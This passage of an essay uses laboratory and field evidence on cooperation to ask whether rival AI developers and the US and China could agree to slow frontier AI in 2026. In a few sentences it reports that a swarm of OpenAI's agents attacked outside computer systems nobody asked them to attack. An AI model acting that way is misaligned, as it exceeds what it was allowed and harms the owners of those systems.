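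The dealers' generosity in the laboratory was thus a poor predictor of how they treated strangers. It may better predict how rivals behave when they deal with each other for years and can check what the others do, though a selfish concern for reputation could produce the same behavior. List also found that dealers who had refused to take part in the laboratory experiment were somewhat less generous at the card show, but the difference was not significant.

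Charitable giving in the laboratory also differs from giving outside it. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which students who had never given to certain charities donated 60 percent of their money to them in the laboratory. In another study, people's generosity in a public goods game had little correlation with their donations to a real public good, an organization that plants trees in cities.

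These studies are weaker evidence against the findings about communication than they appear. They test whether people who are generous in the laboratory are also generous elsewhere, or whether people give the same amount in both places. Talk could raise cooperation in both places even if neither were true. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to vary communication outside the laboratory too.

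A British fruit farm provides a closer parallel. The farm paid its workers according to how much they picked relative to their colleagues, so anyone who worked harder reduced the others' pay. Workers held back only when they could see how much the others were picking, from which Levitt and List conclude that they were not simply altruistic. People in a real workplace thus solved a social dilemma among themselves, at their employer's expense.

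Time is another difference, since most laboratory games last an hour or two. In a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and List, workers who received an unexpected gift worked considerably harder for the first few hours, but no harder than anyone else after that. Goodwill after a friendly meeting might fade just as quickly. Because of such results, Al-Ubaydli and List's *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* calls for more field experiments that connect the laboratory to the settings of interest. They think it is too early to draw strong conclusions without them.

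### Which findings have held up

Hoenow and Pourviseh found that discussing a dilemma also helped Namibian villagers, so the benefit is not limited to students. Promises still helped predict contestants' choices when thousands of pounds were at stake, although contestants broke many of them. People also continued to cooperate at these stakes, but the rates varied so much between settings that they are of little use for predicting what a firm or a state will do.

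Conditional cooperation has carried over less well. Contestants on *Golden Balls* were no more likely to cooperate when their opponent had promised to, and the card dealers returned a buyer's generosity only when their own reputations were at risk. Neither setting closely resembles a repeated public goods game, but both results are reasons to doubt that goodwill alone will sustain an agreement when the parties cannot check whether others are keeping it.

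The studies described here do not show whether experienced negotiators respond to an uncertain threshold as students did, or whether talk inside a real organization makes it compete harder. The threshold result is more likely to carry over, because students stopped cooperating when free riding became profitable, and experienced negotiators should be at least as good at noticing such a change. The effect of talk inside teams depended on loyalty, the pleasure of winning and the rules of the contest, all of which could differ in a company or a ministry.

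## Which of these conditions hold for AI developers and states

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies had made an illegal deal.

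Rival AI developers and states can evidently talk to each other, and they describe the danger in similar terms. In the laboratory, whether talk led to restraint depended on conditions the experimenter chose, such as what players could see and how much the winner received. Developers and states have to accept the existing conditions or agree to change them.

### Few players, but perhaps a last round

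There are only about as many leading AI developers as players in a typical experiment. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk's AI company. They deal with each other repeatedly as they release new models. However, no Chinese company signed, and Chinese developers could catch up if American developers alone slowed down.

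Among states, the group that matters most is even smaller. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that a pause meeting Anthropic's conditions would require both the United States and China to take part.

Repeated play supports cooperation only if the players expect the game to continue. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto each earn 7 when both work hard and 6 when both slack. Suppose each works hard until the other slacks, then slacks in every later round. A player who slacks first earns 8 in that round and 6 in each round after it, which raises their expected total only if the chance of another round is below one half.

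A developer that expects its next model to decide the race would think another round unlikely. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this gives one developer a permanent lead, the race has a last round. People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas learn to defect as the last round approaches. If rivals can keep catching up, the race continues. Developers who disagree about which will happen will also disagree about how far to trust a rival's promise.

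### Talking about safety and talking about pace

The companies have several channels for discussing safety. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). A year later, both joined more than 100 other companies in an open letter calling for "collective action" against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards.

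On December 5, 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The statement is good evidence that close rivals can agree on how to handle a dangerous discovery. But this was probably an easy case, because both companies rely on the same cryptography and neither had an obvious way to profit from publishing an attack on it. The companies did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

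An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but treat a few kinds as automatically illegal. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like one. Safety may not be a defense, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

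Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, moderate if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and large if they all sign a formal agreement. Commitments, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause more effective, but would also help to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

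Competition law therefore seems to discourage the free conversation and mutual promises that worked best in the experiments. It might still allow a company to slow down on its own, since the plaintiffs in the subscribers' lawsuit object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the government task force that meets the companies to discuss the accord.

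Others disagree about whether developers need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest other ways to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate on whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Amodei has asked the government to mediate safety talks or at least enable them.

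Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from talking to each other. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement did not cover how fast either country develops AI.

### What they believe about the danger

The leading companies publicly agree that the danger is serious. Anthropic warned investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Since such warnings are public, each company knows the others have heard them.

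They do not agree, however, on how large the danger is or how soon it will arrive. Amodei bases much of his case on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal forecast, and Felstead points out that Anthropic itself has conceded that rapid progress could still level off.

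The US government puts more weight on the danger of falling behind. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race." On the day the companies signed the accord, President Trump vowed at the launch of a government website not to "stifle" AI. Amodei called the accord "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If these statements reflect what each side believes, the government and the most cautious developers disagree about the payoffs.

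It is also unclear how much the companies believe each other. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," or advertising its products by stressing their dangers. Gizmodo suggests that calls for a slowdown make OpenAI and Anthropic look like champions of safety without requiring much of them. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, such a call is not self-signaling, because a company that plans to race also gains if its rivals slow down.

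Costly actions are better evidence of what a company intends, but OpenAI's are ambiguous. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions," but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

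### An unknown threshold

Laboratory groups usually averted a catastrophe when they knew what would trigger it, and mostly failed when they were very unsure. No developer or government knows at what level of capability AI would cause a catastrophe, or whether there is a single such level. Amodei writes of gaining a year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability," but he doesn't say what those levels are.

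Companies do set their own thresholds. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It still planned to release the model broadly, but with the most powerful cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a threshold marks the point at which a company should add safeguards. Crossing it does not by itself cause a disaster, so it gives rivals much less reason for restraint than the 150-chip threshold gave players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

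Companies could agree on an artificial threshold, such as a test result at which everyone must stop. Anthropic says a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. An agreed threshold would let companies coordinate on a number, but a company that expected to cross the threshold safely would still be tempted to continue.

Rapid progress leaves little time to find out where the danger threshold lies. Felstead cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. Suppose everyone agreed that models become dangerous somewhere between today's task length and eight times that length. At that rate, models would pass through the whole range in three doublings, or about a year.

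The incidents of 2026 could serve as early warnings, but in Hurlstone and colleagues' game only a precise warning measurably raised contributions. When a model breaks into outside systems, people learn that a danger exists but little about where catastrophe begins, so by this comparison the incident is an imprecise warning.

### What rivals can see

In most of the laboratory games, players learned at least the group's total after each round. Developers can see each other's products but not most of the training and testing behind them, which makes agreements harder to sustain. In Susan and Roberto's game, if the partner notices cheating after one round, cheating earns more than cooperating only when the chance of another round is below 50 percent. If the partner takes three rounds to notice, the cheater earns 8 three times before earnings fall to 6, and cheating earns more unless the chance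 of another round is above 79 percent.

The first step of Amodei's plan addresses this problem. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. His precedent is bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

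The accord also calls for outside checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the signatories agreed on in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of their board review compliance by that date.

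These audits may make companies safer without showing rivals much. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. State law adds some public information. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will require reports within 72 hours. A framework or an incident report can reveal careless work, but rivals can't learn from either whether a company has slowed down.

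Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods and exact timing of their cryptographic discoveries, presumably to avoid helping attackers. Greater openness would not be enough on its own, since players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race could see each other's choices and still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Checking on another country is harder than checking on a rival company in the same country. A letter described by Fortune (2026) in July called for tools to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and for countries to coordinate on building those tools. Amodei puts global coordination last among his three steps and warns that compliance is difficult to verify.

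### The prize and the people who want it

Investors offer developers enormous rewards for success. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Several developers have become extremely valuable at the same time, so the race so far looks more like a market in which a lead is worth a lot than a patent race with a single prize. Recursive self-improvement could change that if it turned a small lead into a permanent one.

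Governments also describe advantages to being first. The American action plan, as quoted by Chiang, calls dominance in AI a national security imperative. In a 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic stressed "the need for democracies to keep the lead." Amodei's proposal to slow down is also meant to preserve the American lead. A Chinese reader could reasonably see such an offer of restraint as an attempt to lock in an advantage.

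Amodei's second step, coordination among democracies, might have mixed effects. The Decoder describes this as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, talking within teams usually made them fight harder, but the teams that made peace were also united. A united bloc could race China more effectively, or it could make a more believable offer to slow down.

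Leaders answer to people who want different things. Shareholders usually want growth, and Milinski and colleagues found that voters can favor representatives who promise to contribute less than their share. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. But many employees want restraint. In July, senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers have petitioned the US government, and that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives."

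Employees' views could matter because companies compete for skilled researchers. In the laboratory, group members who expected to explain their decision to teammates competed more, but they were guessing what their teammates wanted. At AI companies, some staff have said what they want. It is hard to judge whether their views outweigh the pressure from investors.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

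Developers have made their own policies depend on what their rivals do. According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to stop development if its models outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with non-binding goals, arguing that a company that pauses alone only lets less careful competitors take the lead. In June, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner."

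OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly.

These are the policies of conditional cooperators, and they are compatible with everyone holding back or with nobody doing so. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a six-month pause in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed its letter but no developer paused. Felstead suggests that no company could be confident the others would follow. Suppose each of the accord's six signatories would hold back only if all five others did. Even if each of the others were independently 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five would do so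 is only 59 percent.

### Who could enforce an agreement

Outside enforcement would reduce the need for such confidence, but the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump described it as "morally binding," and it mentions only that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

The government can still stop a developer. *Fortune* reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Felstead argues that a law requiring all developers to stop at specified capability levels would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for mandatory tests that would let the government block unsafe releases.

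No authority stands above the United States and China in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an international oversight committee in June, but *Gizmodo* notes that they gave no concrete plan for enforcing a slowdown. *Fortune* mentions experts who favor a deal with verification and mutual limits, like those on nuclear arms. Under such a deal, the main deterrent to cheating would be that the other country could resume its own program.

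### The conditions compared

The entries for developers and states in this table are judgements, and several could change quickly.

| Condition | Effect in the laboratory | Developers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few players who meet repeatedly | Supports cooperation if no last round is in sight | Mostly holds, but Chinese rivals stand outside the accord and a decisive lead could end the game | Holds for the United States and China, with the same doubt about a decisive lead |
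| Open talk | Free conversation helps much more than restricted messages | Holds for safety standards, but agreements on pace are legally risky | Governments are free to talk, but the 2024 agreement was narrow |
| Agreement on the payoffs | Common knowledge helps players coordinate | Partly holds, since leaders agree that the danger is serious but not on its size | Weak, since Washington stresses the danger of losing the race |
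| Known threshold | Groups usually avert the loss if they know it and often fail if they are very unsure | Does not hold | Does not hold |
| Visible actions | Players can respond to each other, but may still take risks | Products are visible, but most training is not | Weak, since verification is harder across borders |
| Large prize for being first | Encourages spending, most of all between level rivals | Present, though several companies can prosper at once | Present, in the form of military and economic power |
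| Leaders who answer to others | Often makes leaders less cooperative, depending on what their side wants | Investors reward growth, while many employees want restraint | Leaders may gain support by promising to win |
| Outside enforcement | Helps most when players can also talk | Weak, with a voluntary accord and some state disclosure laws | Absent |

### An assurance game or a dilemma

On the more hopeful reading, developers are in an assurance game. Each would prefer a slowdown that everyone joins, and keeps racing mainly because it expects the others to race. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, the July statement about competitive pressure and the executives' quick agreement with Amodei all fit this reading. If the developers mean what they say, they need to know that the others will hold back too. Talks could help assure them of this, especially if evaluators inside each company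 confirmed what it was doing. In Bornstein and Gilula's experiment, teams whose only reason to compete was fear made peace after meeting.

On the other reading, developers would still gain by racing if everyone else held back. The large rewards for a lead, the secrecy of training and the lack of a known threshold all fit this reading. Companies have also weakened their promises as competition grew, which fits too, although fear of less careful rivals could also explain it. In the laboratory, talk between teams had little effect when greed drove them. When the threshold was very uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg's players made generous pledges and mostly broke them.

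Whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a social dilemma may depend on how large each company thinks the danger is. Suppose a company is worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in June 2026 according to Bloomberg Government, and could gain $50 billion by secretly breaking a slowdown. If a disaster would wipe out the company, the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain only when cheating raises the chance of disaster by more than 50/965, or about 5 percentage points. For the same technology, a company that estimates the increase at 10 points is in an assurance game, while one that estimates it at 1 point is in a dilemma.

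A company can't lose more than it is worth, so this calculation leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Leaders who care about that harm, or about their own survival, would hold back at a much lower probability of catastrophe. A very large loss can also justify restraint when nobody knows where the threshold is. This is a serious argument for the hopeful reading, but it works only if leaders believe their own company's restraint would noticeably lower the risk. A company that expects someone else to build the same system a few months later may believe its restraint would reduce the risk by almost nothing.

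Which of the two readings applies probably depends on what an agreement covers. Agreements on how to handle cryptographic weaknesses, test models or report incidents require little of each company and protect all of them, so they look like assurance games. Companies have already cooperated on some of these. An agreement to slow the development of the most capable models would require companies to give up much more and would be harder to check. As of December 2026, it looks closer to a dilemma with an unknown threshold, although outside evaluators and a legal mandate could change that.

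The evidence for an assurance game is weaker between the United States and China. *Fortune* notes that many people believe a pause would give China an advantage. A government that expects its rival to continue has no reason to stop. Talk could reduce that fear if both governments would prefer to slow down together, but it would help less if either would use the other's restraint to pull ahead. The American action plan's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance suggests a wish to pull ahead, though the plan's supporters may see dominance as the only reliable protection against a Chinese lead.
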